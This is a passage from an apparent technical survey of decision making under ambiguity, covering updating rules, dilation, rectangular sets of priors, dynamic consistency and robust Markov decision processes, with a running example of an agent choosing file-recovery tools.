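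An intermediate threshold doesn't always produce an intermediate choice. Kovach describes an urn with red, blue and yellow balls, where the agent's priors are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and all mixtures of them. At the start, a bet that pays 10 on red is worth 1 and a bet that pays 10 on blue is worth 2. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, both full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood agents are indifferent between the bets. The full Bayesian agent gives red a probability from 1/4 to 3/4, and the maximum-likelihood agent gives it exactly 1/2. But an agent with threshold ρ = 1/2 discards the third prior and the mixtures close to it, so its probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.75. It then values the bet on red at 3 and the bet on blue at 2.5, which reverses its initial ranking.

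Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a more general framework in which the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and gives up the others. Full Bayesian updating, maximum-likelihood updating and, as Kovach points out, Kovach's rule are all special cases. A rule of this kind may describe learning better, but the agent still can't follow both plans once tool C is available if its revised preferences depend only on the message.

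### When both rules give the same answer

For some sets of priors it makes no difference which rule the agent uses. One common example is a set built around a best guess π: the agent gives π a weight of 1 − ε and allows any distribution at all for the remaining ε. After E, by the formulas of Eichberger and colleagues, a fully pessimistic agent has the same revised set under both rules, again built around the best guess. The weight on "any distribution" rises from ε to

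ε / ((1 − ε)π(E) + ε)

so a more surprising observation leaves the agent with more ambiguity. If ε is 0.1 and the best guess gave E a probability of 0.1, the weight rises to about 0.53.

The agent can still abandon its plan. Suppose its best guess in task 2 is that the three states are equally likely, with ε = 0.2, and it can choose between tool A and a cautious tool that recovers something worth 4 from either format. At the start, the plan with tool A is worth 2.67 and the plan with the cautious tool is worth 2.13. After "not intact", tool A is worth 3.64 and the cautious tool is worth 4 under both rules, so the agent switches to the cautious tool.

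The rules also agree if every prior gave the observation the same probability. Halpern and Leung note that such an observation carries no information about which prior is right. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore keeps and updates every prior, as full Bayesian updating does.

### Dilation

The same condition allows **dilation**, in which an observation widens the agent's range of probabilities whatever the observation turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman gave the standard treatment of dilation in 1993. It can occur with just two coins.

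Someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads with an unknown probability b, anywhere from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent. The agent sees neither coin and hears only whether they match. The probability of a match is ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½ for every b. Bayes' rule then gives:

- P(fair coin is heads | match) = ½b / ½ = b
- P(fair coin is heads | no match) = ½(1 − b) / ½ = 1 − b

Before the message, the agent knew that the fair coin's probability of heads was exactly 1/2. After either message, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A bet of 10 on the fair coin was worth 5 and is now worth 0.

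Suppose the agent can exchange the bet on the coins for a sure payoff of 4 after it hears the message. It plans to keep the bet, since 5 is more than 4, but it will take the 4 whichever message it hears, and it could work this out beforehand. In the restore task, by contrast, the agent follows its plan if the copy turns out to be intact.

Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't help, because every value of b gives the message a probability of 1/2. For the same reason, every prior passes Kovach's test at any threshold, and Cheng's rule leaves the set unchanged. An agent can face this problem when it compares two results, learns only whether they agree, and knows the reliability of one source but not the other.

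The arithmetic behind the widening is correct. Once the agent knows that the coins match, a bet on the fair coin is also a bet on the other coin, whose odds it never knew. The conflict with the plan arises because the agent uses a different worst case after each message, b = 0 after "match" and b = 1 after "no match". But no single value of b makes the bet bad after both messages. If b is 0, for example, the fair coin is certain to be heads when the coins don't match.

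Cheng shows that someone else could exploit this. In one published scheme, a sender influences a receiver through a deliberately ambiguous source of signals. The sender does better than with any unambiguous source if the receiver uses full Bayesian updating, but worse than with the best unambiguous source if the receiver discards even slightly implausible priors. Cheng then constructs a scheme in which every candidate prior gives each signal the same probability, as with the coins. The receiver behaves the same way under either rule, and the sender still gains.

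Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, finds a similar widening in a policy decision. A policy's effect on a study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect on the target population differs by at most 1. Under every prior, the expected effect on the target population is 0. The decision maker then sees a signal that identifies the study effect correctly with probability 0.9. The expected effect on the target population now lies between 0.8 and 2.4 after a favourable signal, and between −2.4 and −0.8 after an unfavourable one. This is milder than the coin case, because the signal tells her something useful. But the worst-case expected effects after the two signals average −0.8, whereas approving the policy regardless of the signal was worth 0 beforehand. A more accurate signal makes this gap larger.

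Lim argues that this gap comes from beliefs the decision maker never held, because judging each signal by its own worst prior combines different priors. He would let her choose by her updated priors only if averaging the updated sets gives back her original set. The two-coin example fails this test because, if b = 0 after "match" and b = 1 after "no match", averaging over the two messages gives the fair coin zero probability of landing heads, which no prior in the original set allows.

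## When does rectangularity keep plan and later choice in agreement, and what does it cost?

A maxmin agent in the restore task departs from its plan because it evaluates the whole plan under one prior, but evaluates each later choice under whichever prior is worst given the message it has received. The agent avoids this conflict if its set of priors contains every prior it could assemble from those later worst cases. Such a set is called rectangular.

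### What makes a set rectangular

Suppose the agent will learn whether E₁ or E₂ is true. Any prior then has three parts: the probability α of E₁, a distribution μ₁ over the states given E₁, and a distribution μ₂ over the states given E₂. A set of priors C is **rectangular** for this message if the agent can take each part from a different prior in C and the result always belongs to C. Savochkin and colleagues write the condition as

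C = { αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂ : α in [a, b], μ₁ in C₁, μ₂ in C₂ }

Here [a, b] is the range of probabilities that the priors in C assign to E₁. The agent gets the set C₁ by updating every prior in C on E₁, and the set C₂ by updating every prior in C on E₂.

Epstein and Schneider define the property for any number of steps. Let P_t(ω) be the set of updated priors that the agent holds at time t if the true state is ω. Let P_t⁺¹(ω) be the set of next-step distributions, meaning the probabilities that those priors give to what the agent may learn at t + 1. The original set is rectangular if, for every t and ω,

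P_t(ω) = { ∫ p(ω′) dm(ω′) : m in P_t⁺¹(ω), and p(ω′) in P_{t+1}(ω′) for every ω′ }

Each member of the right-hand side is an average of updated priors, one for each situation the agent could be in after the next step, weighted by a next-step distribution m. Any m can be combined with any choice of updated priors. The right-hand side always contains the original set of priors, because m and the updated priors can all come from the same prior. The condition therefore only requires the set to include the combinations whose parts come from different priors as well.

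A modeller can choose any set of next-step distributions for each point in the tree, and exactly one rectangular set will fit those choices.

### The theorem

Epstein and Schneider's result is simplest when payoffs arrive only at the end, as in the restore task. An agent's maxmin preferences at every point in the tree are then dynamically consistent if and only if each of its sets of priors is rectangular and it updates them by applying Bayes' rule to every prior. This parallels the result for a Bayesian with a single prior.

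Epstein and Schneider also assume consequentialism. Their full theorem allows payoffs at every step and requires every prior to assign positive probability to every possible event. Without that requirement, an agent could be indifferent between two plans at the start, then strictly prefer one of them after receiving a message that had zero probability under its worst prior.

With a rectangular set, full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating give the same set of posteriors. A maximum-likelihood agent keeps only the priors with the highest α, but the set combines that α with every μ₁ in C₁, so the agent still has all of C₁ after it learns E₁. The same holds for Kovach's rule at any threshold.

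### Why backward induction works

Let h be a plan, h_t what it yields at time t, and β the factor by which the agent discounts each further period. A maxmin agent values the rest of the plan at

V_t(h) = min over p in P_t of E_p[ u(h_t) + βu(h_{t+1}) + β²u(h_{t+2}) + … ]

Each p consists of a next-step distribution m and an updated prior p(ω′) for each situation at t + 1, so the expectation equals

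u(h_t) + β E_m[ E_{p(ω′)}[ u(h_{t+1}) + βu(h_{t+2}) + … ] ]

If the set is rectangular, each p(ω′) can vary without affecting m or the others. No weight in m is negative, so the sum is lowest when each inner expectation is as low as it can be. The lowest value of an inner expectation is V_{t+1} in that situation, which gives the recursion

V_t(h) = min over m in P_t⁺¹ of E_m[ u(h_t) + βV_{t+1}(h) ]

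Without rectangularity, all the parts would have to come from a single prior. That prior might not be the worst for every branch, so V_t could be higher than the right-hand side.

The recursion ensures that backward induction produces an optimal plan. If the agent improves its continuation in one branch and leaves the others alone, V_{t+1} rises in that branch and V_t can't fall. Robust reinforcement learning also relies on rectangular sets. Epstein and Schneider add that a modeller often needs only the recursion and the next-step distributions, not the full set of priors.

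### The hull of the restore task

An agent whose set isn't rectangular can replace it with its **rectangular hull**, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Bastianello and colleagues work this out for an example with the same numbers as the restore task.

Let t be the probability that the check returns "not intact", and p the probability of format A given that message. In the original set, q determines both: t is 1/3 + q and p is (1/3) / (1/3 + q). As q goes from 0 to 2/3, t rises from 1/3 to 1 and p falls from 1 to 1/3, and their product is always 1/3, the known probability of format A. In the hull, t and p each range from 1/3 to 1 independently. The three states then have these probabilities:

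- Format A: tp, anywhere from 1/9 to 1.
- Format B: t(1 − p), anywhere from 0 to 2/3.
- Copy intact: 1 − t, anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

The agent no longer treats the probability of format A as known. The prior under which this probability is 1/9 combines the value of t at q = 0 with the value of p at q = 2/3, although q can't have both values. In the triangle of all distributions over the three states, the original set is a line segment, while the hull covers 16/27 of the area.

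The table shows what this does to the plans, including those that use tool C, which yields 6 with either format.

| Task and plan | Value with the original set | Value with the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, tool A if needed | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| Task 1, tool B if needed | 20/3 | 0 |
| Task 1, tool C if needed | 6 | 6 |
| Task 2, tool A if needed | 10/3 | 10/9 |
| Task 2, tool B if needed | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2, tool C if needed | 2 | 2 |

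Tool B loses all its value in task 1 because the hull contains the prior with t = 1 and p = 1, under which format A is certain. The original set does not contain this prior, because in that set format B has probability 2/3 whenever an intact copy is impossible.

The recursion gives the same values. After "not intact", tool A is worth 10/3. In task 1, the plan with tool A is therefore worth the minimum over t of (10/3)t + 10(1 − t), which is 10/3 at t = 1. In task 2 it is worth the minimum of (10/3)t, which is 10/9 at t = 1/3.

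With tools A and B available, the agent now plans to use tool A in both tasks, and it still prefers tool A after the check. This holds for any payoff k between 0 and 10 for an intact copy. If tool C is also available, the agent plans to use C in both tasks and does so.

### What the agent gives up

The agent gives up the Ellsberg choice to stay consistent. In task 1, "tool B if needed" had a known 2/3 chance of success, which should appeal to an ambiguity-averse agent. The agent now plans to use tool A instead, even though tool A's chance of success could be as low as 1/3.

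Replacing a set of priors with its hull doesn't change the updated sets, so after the check the agent still uses the same tool as a full Bayesian agent that started from the original set. The hull makes the plan match this later choice but doesn't improve the choice. Judged by the original priors, using tool A in task 1 is worth 10/3, half as much as the plan the agent gave up.

The hull can also reverse a preference that holds under every original prior. Suppose the agent must choose between task 2 with only tool A installed and task 1 with only tool B installed. The first option succeeds if the backup is in format A and the second succeeds otherwise, with known probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. With the hull, the agent values the first at 10/9 and the second at 0, so it chooses the first, which is half as likely to succeed. Bastianello and colleagues report this reversal for the corresponding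 bets and interpret it as reflecting greater ambiguity. The choice would look like a mistake to an operator who knew the original probabilities.

These drawbacks remain when the priors are less extreme than in the restore task. If q lies between 1/6 and 1/2, like the unknown colour's probability in Epstein and Schneider's urn, format A's probability ranges from 1/5 to 5/9 in the hull. Tool B's value in task 1 then drops from 20/3 to 40/9, below tool A's value of 5, so the agent's plan for task 1 still changes.

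The agent also cannot solve the problem by shrinking its set of priors. If any two priors in the restore task have different values of q, combining t from one with p from the other gives format A a probability other than 1/3, so the combined prior lies outside the original set. The only rectangular subsets are therefore single priors, and an agent that adopted one would no longer be averse to ambiguity.

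### Possible models and priors used for choice

Epstein and Schneider answer part of this objection by distinguishing the set of probability models the agent thinks possible from the set that represents its preferences. Because the second set represents preferences, it also reflects how the agent reasons, including its use of backward induction. An agent can therefore think that only the original priors are possible and still choose as if every prior in the hull were possible.

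Epstein and Schneider illustrate this with a set that contains every model within a given relative-entropy distance of a reference model. Economists who work on robust control have used such sets, which are not rectangular. Epstein and Schneider would build the set's rectangular hull from its next-step distributions. They know of no intuitively appealing choice that this hull would rule out, but they concede that they can't prove there is none.

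This reply helps explain why an agent with the hull isn't necessarily wrong about the backup. It could still report that format A has probability 1/3. But the reply doesn't justify the agent's choice to turn down a plan that it knows has a 2/3 chance of success.

Their second argument is that many dynamic models describe uncertainty one step at a time, which produces a rectangular set from the start. In their **ambiguous random walk**, a quantity goes up or down by 1 in each period. The agent knows only that the probability of an upward step lies between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ, between 0 and 1, measures the ambiguity. The same interval applies after every history. At κ = 0 the model is an ordinary random walk.

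A rectangular set expresses more than uncertainty about one fixed probability, because it lets the probability of an upward step depend on earlier steps. Let κ = 0.2, so that this probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and consider a bet that pays 10 if the first two steps go in opposite directions. In the worst case, the second step repeats the first with probability 0.6, whichever direction the first step took. The bet then wins with probability 0.4 and is worth 4. If the agent instead believed that a single unknown probability θ governed both steps, the bet would win with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is at least 0.48, so its worst-case value would be 4.8.

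A rectangular set therefore suits an agent that thinks the odds may differ from step to step and may depend on what has happened so far. An agent calling several unrelated services of unknown reliability may well fit this description. A rectangular set poorly represents the uncertainty of an agent that is unsure about one fixed fact that affects several steps.

Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in the urn example. They attribute the problem to choices that depend on more than the agent will learn from its next message. In the restore task, the agent knows that "format B or intact" has a 2/3 chance. The check separates those two states, so the agent can't express this knowledge as a claim about the next message or as a claim about what follows each message. Whether the hull loses information therefore depends on whether the agent has knowledge that connects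 different branches.

### Axioms that lead to the hull

Bastianello and colleagues give a more direct defence. They start from the unanimous ranking in the previous section, treat each prior as an expert's opinion, and ask which experts a decision maker should add to avoid later reversals. Their Coherence axiom requires the enlarged group to rank bets on the coming message as the original group did, and to keep the original group's rankings after each message. Under their Prudence axiom, the enlarged group agrees on a ranking only if all the original experts supported it.

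They then add as many experts as these axioms allow and prove that the enlarged group is the rectangular hull. Each new expert combines one original expert's probabilities for the messages with other original experts' probabilities after each message. A decision maker who uses the maxmin rule with this larger group makes dynamically consistent choices.

*Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) starts from a conflict like the one with two coins. An urn holds 100 balls in four colours, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is blue or yellow and a sure 1/2. It will first learn which pair the ball's colour belongs to, red and blue or yellow and pink.

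As with the coins, the bet starts with a known 1/2 chance of winning. Either message makes that chance ambiguous, and the agent then prefers the sure amount. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to prefer the sure amount at the start too, even though the two options have the same expected value under every prior.

Ceron and Vergopoulos resolve this by limiting when the agent must follow its original priors. Their Consistency axiom requires it to follow a ranking shared by all those priors only when the options leave nothing uncertain after the next step, because such options provide no hedge across later branches. The Caution axiom applies when one option is ambiguous and the next message will settle the other's payoff. The agent then prefers the option that will be settled, unless the ambiguous one is unanimously better after at least one message. Consistency implies that the agent's priors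 all lie inside the hull, and adding Caution implies that the agent uses the whole hull.

In the urn, the hull breaks the link between red and yellow and between blue and pink. The bet is then worth 0 at the start, so the agent plans to take the sure 1/2. Ceron and Vergopoulos interpret this as the agent anticipating its later preferences and building them into its current ones.

Both defences take dynamic consistency as a goal and derive the hull from it, so they will persuade only those who think the goal justifies its drawbacks. Bastianello and colleagues quote an objection from Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find dynamic consistency compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. In their view, an agent could reasonably come to prefer a bet after a message because it now seems less ambiguous than the alternative. Ceron and Vergopoulos leave open whether their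 axioms are acceptable principles of rationality, and suggest that the debate should now focus on that question.

### A different order of information

Rectangularity is defined relative to the order in which the agent receives information. Suppose the agent in the restore task first learned whether the live copy was damaged with a backup in format A and, if not, later learned which of the other two states held. The probability of a "yes" is exactly 1/3, and after a "no", format B can have any probability from 0 to 1. The original set contains every combination of these probabilities, so it is rectangular for this order, and the agent can keep its known probability and stay consistent.

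The hull from the previous calculation is not rectangular for this new order. Priors in the hull that give format A a probability of 1/9 all give format B a probability of 1/4 after a "no", whereas other priors in the hull allow anything from 0 to 1. An agent that wanted consistency under both orders would have to enlarge its set again, to include every distribution that gives format A at least 1/9. That set is not rectangular for the first order, and repairing it lowers the limit to 1/81. Each further round squares the limit, so the process ends only when the agent treats every distribution as possible, which makes tools A and B worthless in both tasks.

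Lim discusses a similar limit in statistics, where an agent sees data and then learns the true value of a parameter. Statisticians often combine a set of priors for the parameter with one fixed model of how the parameter produces the data. The resulting set is rectangular if the agent learns the parameter first and the data second. Lim notes that some writers call such sets rectangular without stating the order, which can mislead because in practice the agent sees the data first. From a 2018 result by Ellis, Lim concludes that if the model never rules out any observation, no such set can be rectangular for both orders unless the agent started with a single prior.

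Lim also asks when the hull for the practical order leaves the agent's original beliefs about the parameter intact. In the policy example from the previous section, the hull adds no beliefs about the effect on the target population if the decision maker knows only that this effect lies within 1 of the study effect. If she also knows that the expected target effect is 0, the hull contains priors that violate this restriction, and if the signal is perfectly accurate, the restriction does not constrain the hull at all.

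Lim's general result covers cases where every prior gives the data the same probabilities. The hull preserves the original beliefs exactly when the agent's ambiguity is separate within each group of parameter values that the data can't tell apart. It loses any knowledge that links the groups, such as the zero average. Lim accepts the hull as a more cautious standard when it preserves the original beliefs, but rejects it when it loses this knowledge, because it then changes how the agent ranks actions that don't depend on the data.

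Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to rectangularity because it depends on the order of information. In a passage that Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, they argue that a sensible theory of updating shouldn't cover only the situations where it gives the desired results and leave out slight changes in the information. Replacing the original set with its hull technically answers this objection, since every set has a hull for every order. But the agent's initial preferences then depend on which check it expects to run first, even if the payoffs and the evidence about the backup are the same. This is a problem for an agent that chooses its own diagnostic commands, because it has no fixed order from which to build the hull.

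### Counterparts in other models

In the smooth ambiguity model, the conditions for being both consequentialist and dynamically consistent are stricter in some respects. Savochkin and colleagues consider a single message with two possible values, each of which leaves at least two states open. They find that a smoothly ambiguity-averse agent can have both properties in three cases, including when there is no ambiguity about the message and when there is none about what follows it.

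The third case allows ambiguity at both stages but requires constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes the agent's ranking. The agent's beliefs must also be such that, given either value of the message, its ranking of the remaining options doesn't depend on the probability it had assigned to that value. This condition on beliefs plays the role of rectangularity, but a maxmin agent needs only a rectangular set of priors, with no further restriction on its attitude to ambiguity.

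In the variational model of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, the agent computes an option's expected utility under every prior, adds a penalty that is larger for less plausible priors, and values the option at the lowest total. Dynamic consistency then requires the penalty on a prior to equal a penalty on its next-step probabilities plus the discounted expected penalty on its later conditional distributions. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for priors in the set and infinite for all others, and the condition on penalties reduces to rectangularity.

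## How does robust reinforcement learning deal with the same conflict?

Reinforcement learning studies agents that act step by step to collect reward. Robust reinforcement learning applies the maxmin rule to such agents, and it usually avoids the conflict between plan and later choice by allowing only rectangular sets of priors. Consistency over time is a by-product of this restriction, which researchers adopted mainly because it makes a good plan feasible to compute, as Wang and Si (2026) explain in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*.

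### The robust Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions and rewards. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which doesn't depend on anything earlier. A policy gives the agent's choice after every possible history, so it is a plan. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state.

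In a **robust Markov decision process**, the agent knows only that the transition model P lies in some set 𝒫. It looks for the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E_{π,P}[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Once the policy is fixed, each model in 𝒫 gives a probability distribution over histories, so this is maxmin expected utility with a set of priors. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) describes it as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary called nature then picks the worst model for that policy.

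### Two kinds of rectangular set

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, define the two usual forms. A set is **(s,a)-rectangular** if nature can choose the next-state probabilities separately for every pair of state and action:

𝒫 = { P : P(· | s, a) in 𝒫_{s,a} for every s and a }

It is **s-rectangular** if nature chooses separately for every state, but makes one joint choice for all the actions available there:

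𝒫 = { P : P(· | s, ·) in 𝒫_s for every s }

In the rectangular hull of the restore task, format A has a probability p between 1/3 and 1 after "not intact", so tool A works with probability p and tool B with probability 1 − p. In an s-rectangular set, the same p applies to both tools. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, p can differ between tools, so it can be 1/3 for tool A and 1 for tool B. With either set, the worst-case value is 10/3 for tool A and 0 for tool B.

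The two cases give different values to a coin toss between the tools. With a shared p, the toss succeeds half the time whatever p is, so it is worth 5, more than either tool alone. If nature can choose separately for each tool, the toss is worth only 5/3 and the agent should use tool A. More generally, Ho and colleagues note that an (s,a)-rectangular problem always has an optimal policy without randomising, while an s-rectangular one may not. The difference is, in effect, whether nature chooses after the agent's action is drawn or before.

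The coin toss recreates a smaller version of the original conflict. If the coin selects tool B, the agent holds an option worth 0 and would rather toss again. It faces this choice if it records the result and reconsiders before acting, but not if it tosses and acts in a single step.

### The robust Bellman equation

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the value V(s) of being in state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫_{s,a} of Σ p(s′)[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

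where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and nature chooses from 𝒫_s.

Suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads to a state worth 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its worst-case value is 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4. A second action, which also earns nothing immediately but always leads to a state worth 6.5, is worth 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, so the robust agent takes it. An agent that assumed a probability of 0.7 would value the first action at 6.3 and prefer it.

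A calculation like this for one state is called a backup. Robust value iteration repeats it for every state, and each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge from any starting guess. Ho and colleagues trace the first efficient methods for this to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), although work on robust Markov decision processes goes back to the 1970s. Their own algorithms are also efficient for many s-rectangular sets, often needing only a logarithmic factor more computation than an ordinary Markov decision process.

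The condition used in the 2005 papers is rectangularity in another notation. Nature chooses the next-step distribution P(· | s, a) separately from the distributions for later states, as Epstein and Schneider's condition requires. The two conditions match exactly if no state can occur twice, for instance because the state records the whole history. If the agent can return to a state, they match exactly only if nature can choose differently on the second visit.

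### One fixed model or a new choice at every step

This last requirement separates the problem in which nature fixes one transition model for the whole episode from the problem in which nature can choose again from the set at every step.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much they can differ. The agent repeatedly leaves a hub by one of two actions, reaches a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, and returns to the hub. In one of the two possible models, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state. In the other model, the outcomes are swapped.

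If nature keeps one model, the agent can toss a coin on the first trip, see where it ends up, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this policy is worth about 4.29, while the best stationary policy, which tosses a coin on every trip, is worth about 2.37. If nature can switch models between trips, the first trip reveals nothing about the next, and 2.37 is the most the agent can guarantee.

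The two-model set is s-rectangular, since only the probabilities at the hub are uncertain. But it isn't convex, because it leaves out mixtures of the two models. Adding the mixtures lets nature choose a model in which both actions reach the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing useful to learn, and the value is 2.37 even if nature must keep the same model throughout.

Grand-Clément proves that for any compact, convex, s-rectangular set, some stationary policy is optimal against a fixed model. (Compactness ensures that the worst case exists.) Against a stationary policy, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the transition probabilities it can choose. Nature therefore gains nothing by varying its choice over time, and the problems with fixed and time-varying models have the same value.

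For (s,a)-rectangular sets, compactness is enough. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) describes this equivalence for discounted rewards. It also builds on earlier results to cover long-run averages, where a single stationary, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state.

### Why solving again midway can change the policy

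The two problems come apart when one unknown number affects several states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in either of two states with probability 1/2 each, and takes one action. The same unknown p, anywhere from 0 to 1, affects the rewards in both:

- In the first state, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p.
- In the second state, a safe action pays 0 and a risky one has an expected reward of 2p − 1.

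Before the agent knows which state it will start in, its best plan is to take the risky action half the time in the second state. This plan is worth ½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1), which is 1/4 for every p. As p rises, the risky action becomes more valuable and the first state becomes less valuable, so each state hedges the other.

Now suppose the agent reaches the second state and solves the problem again. The first state can no longer provide a hedge, and the worst case for the risky action is −1, so the agent switches to the safe action. But a policy that always plays safe in the second state has a worst-case value of 0 when evaluated from the start, because p could be 1, so the agent loses its guarantee of 1/4 by replanning.

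Neither full Bayesian nor maximum-likelihood updating prevents this, because every value of p gave the second state the same probability.

If nature can choose p separately in the two states, it uses p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second. The agent plans to take the safe action from the start and does so, which gives a value of 0. More generally, the robust Bellman equation calculates each state's value as if the problem began there. Solving it again from a later state, with the same uncertainty set and rewards, gives the same values. The agent therefore never has a reason to depart from its policy, but it gives up the hedge to achieve this consistency.

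Because nature can choose again, the agent also no longer benefits from experience. In the hub example, an agent facing a fixed model should remember its first trip. If it solved the problem from scratch on each return, with both models still in its set, it would keep tossing coins and collect 2.37 instead of 4.29.

### Why realistic sets are rarely rectangular

Real uncertainty often has links of this kind. Wang and Si give the example of a model estimated from data. Fitting all the transition probabilities together gives a joint confidence region, which limits their total deviation from the estimates. If one probability is far from its estimate, the others must be closer to theirs. A rectangular set would let all of them take their worst values at once.

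Their second example is a medical model in which a few underlying factors, such as a patient's genetic background, affect many transitions. A software agent has the same problem if it doesn't know whether a server is misconfigured, since that one fact could determine whether a dozen commands succeed.

Keeping these links makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems. This holds even when the set is convex and defined by simple linear constraints.

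The proof uses the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once and ends where it started. Each point becomes a state, with a reward of 1 at the starting point, and the agent has no choices. Nature chooses transition probabilities along the network's links, under the constraint that the probabilities of entering each point also sum to 1. To minimise the reward, nature delays getting back to the start as long as possible. With n points and discount factor γ, the worst-case return equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when such a route exists, and is higher otherwise. Calculating the worst case would therefore solve the route problem, which is known to be hard.

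The best policy may also need to remember the past, because earlier outcomes can reveal something about the model that matters later. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and coauthors that (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which a Bellman equation works whatever the rewards are. To keep the links between states, an agent therefore has to remember more than its current state. Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, for example, carries forward the value of ruled-out branches.

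### Learning as a substitute for rectangularity

Wang and Si show that the difficulty is smaller when only the long-run average reward counts. They assume that nature picks one model and never changes it, and they allow the uncertainty in different states to be linked in any way. A policy's regret is how much less reward it has collected after T steps than the best achievable average would have given. Their main theorem is that a learning policy is optimal in the worst case if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, uniformly over all models in the set.

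No policy can guarantee more than the best average achievable under the least favourable model. A policy whose regret grows slowly reaches the best average under every model, including the least favourable one, so it achieves this upper limit without the agent having to identify that model in advance.

Such policies don't always exist, and Wang and Si construct a case in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to T. They prove that such policies do exist under a condition called weak communication, which roughly means that no early mistake can trap the agent in a worse part of the task. The restore task fails this condition because the agent gets only one attempt with a tool.

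A policy can also start very poorly and still have a good long-run average reward. Wang and Si measure this with the **transient value**, the total reward up to a given time minus what the guaranteed average would have produced. The transient value of ordinary learning policies falls without limit because they never stop exploring.

In Wang and Si's alternative, the agent begins by following the best stationary policy for the worst model, while a statistical test checks whether that model fits the observations. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a learning method for the rest of the current period. Later periods are longer, and false alarms become rarer. Wang and Si prove that this policy is still optimal in the long run and that its transient value never falls below a fixed bound.

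This policy switches from caution to learning after surprising data, but the switch is part of the original plan, so it isn't an inconsistency. The policy offers little protection in a task of a hundred steps, because a fixed bound can still be large compared with the reward from so short a task.

### A planner that shrinks its set and replans

A practical alternative is to use a rectangular set but make it smaller as evidence arrives. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, do this for a simulated surveillance aircraft. The aircraft moves between locations, each of which contains one of several known types of threat. It wants to gather information without being detected, and at first every type of threat is possible everywhere. Its loop has four steps:

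1. Build a rectangular set from the threat types still possible at each location, and solve the robust Bellman equation.
2. Follow the resulting policy, alternating between sensing and moving.
3. After each sensing action, update the probabilities of the threat types at that location by Bayes' rule. Discard any type whose probability has become too low, and settle on a single type once its probability is high enough.
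4. Return to step 1 after a fixed number of steps.

Choi and Li compare this planner with one that never shrinks its set and one that always trusts the most probable threat type. Each planner ran 100 times on a grid of 12 locations. The readings were normally distributed in the first experiment and more irregular in the second. The table gives averages over the runs.

| Planner | Reward, first experiment | Detections, first experiment | Reward, second experiment | Detections, second experiment |
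|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking set | 9,861 | 39 | 4,417 | 77 |
| Most probable type | −7,782 | 241 | −154 | 109 |
| Fixed set | 191 | 90 | −1,998 | 88 |

The planner with the shrinking set also earned the highest total reward in a third experiment, on every network tested, and these networks had 9 to 40 locations. These results support updating the set, but the conditions were favourable because the true threat type was always among the candidates and affected only the rewards, not the transitions.

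Choi and Li's stability theorem bounds the difference between the robust solution and the solution for the most probable types at the same planning time. This difference disappears as the sets shrink to the true types. Their experiments measure reward, detections, learning speed and computing time. Neither the theorem nor the experiments test whether each plan is consistent with the next.

The plans can change for several reasons. The planner treats its current set as permanent, although further readings should shrink that set. While planning, it also holds constant a bonus for visiting neglected locations, but it updates the bonus as the aircraft moves. Its policy depends only on the aircraft's location and on whether it is due to sense or move, so the plan has no separate instructions for different sensor readings. When a reading makes the planner switch from a cautious sensing mode to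 a bolder one, it may only be adding an instruction that the plan left out.

The planner also learns and plans under different assumptions. Its Bayesian update assumes that each location has one fixed threat type, but its robust Bellman equation lets nature use a different type against each action there. Testing for actual inconsistency would require computing in advance which action the planner would commit to for each possible reading, then comparing those actions with the ones it takes when the reading arrives.

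## What does an agent lose by replanning afresh, and does foreseeing its own replanning help?

If an agent starts task 1 with the original set of priors and updates every prior, it plans to use tool B but then uses tool A. The agent loses when it pays for something because of a plan it won't carry out.

### A naive agent pays for a tool it won't use

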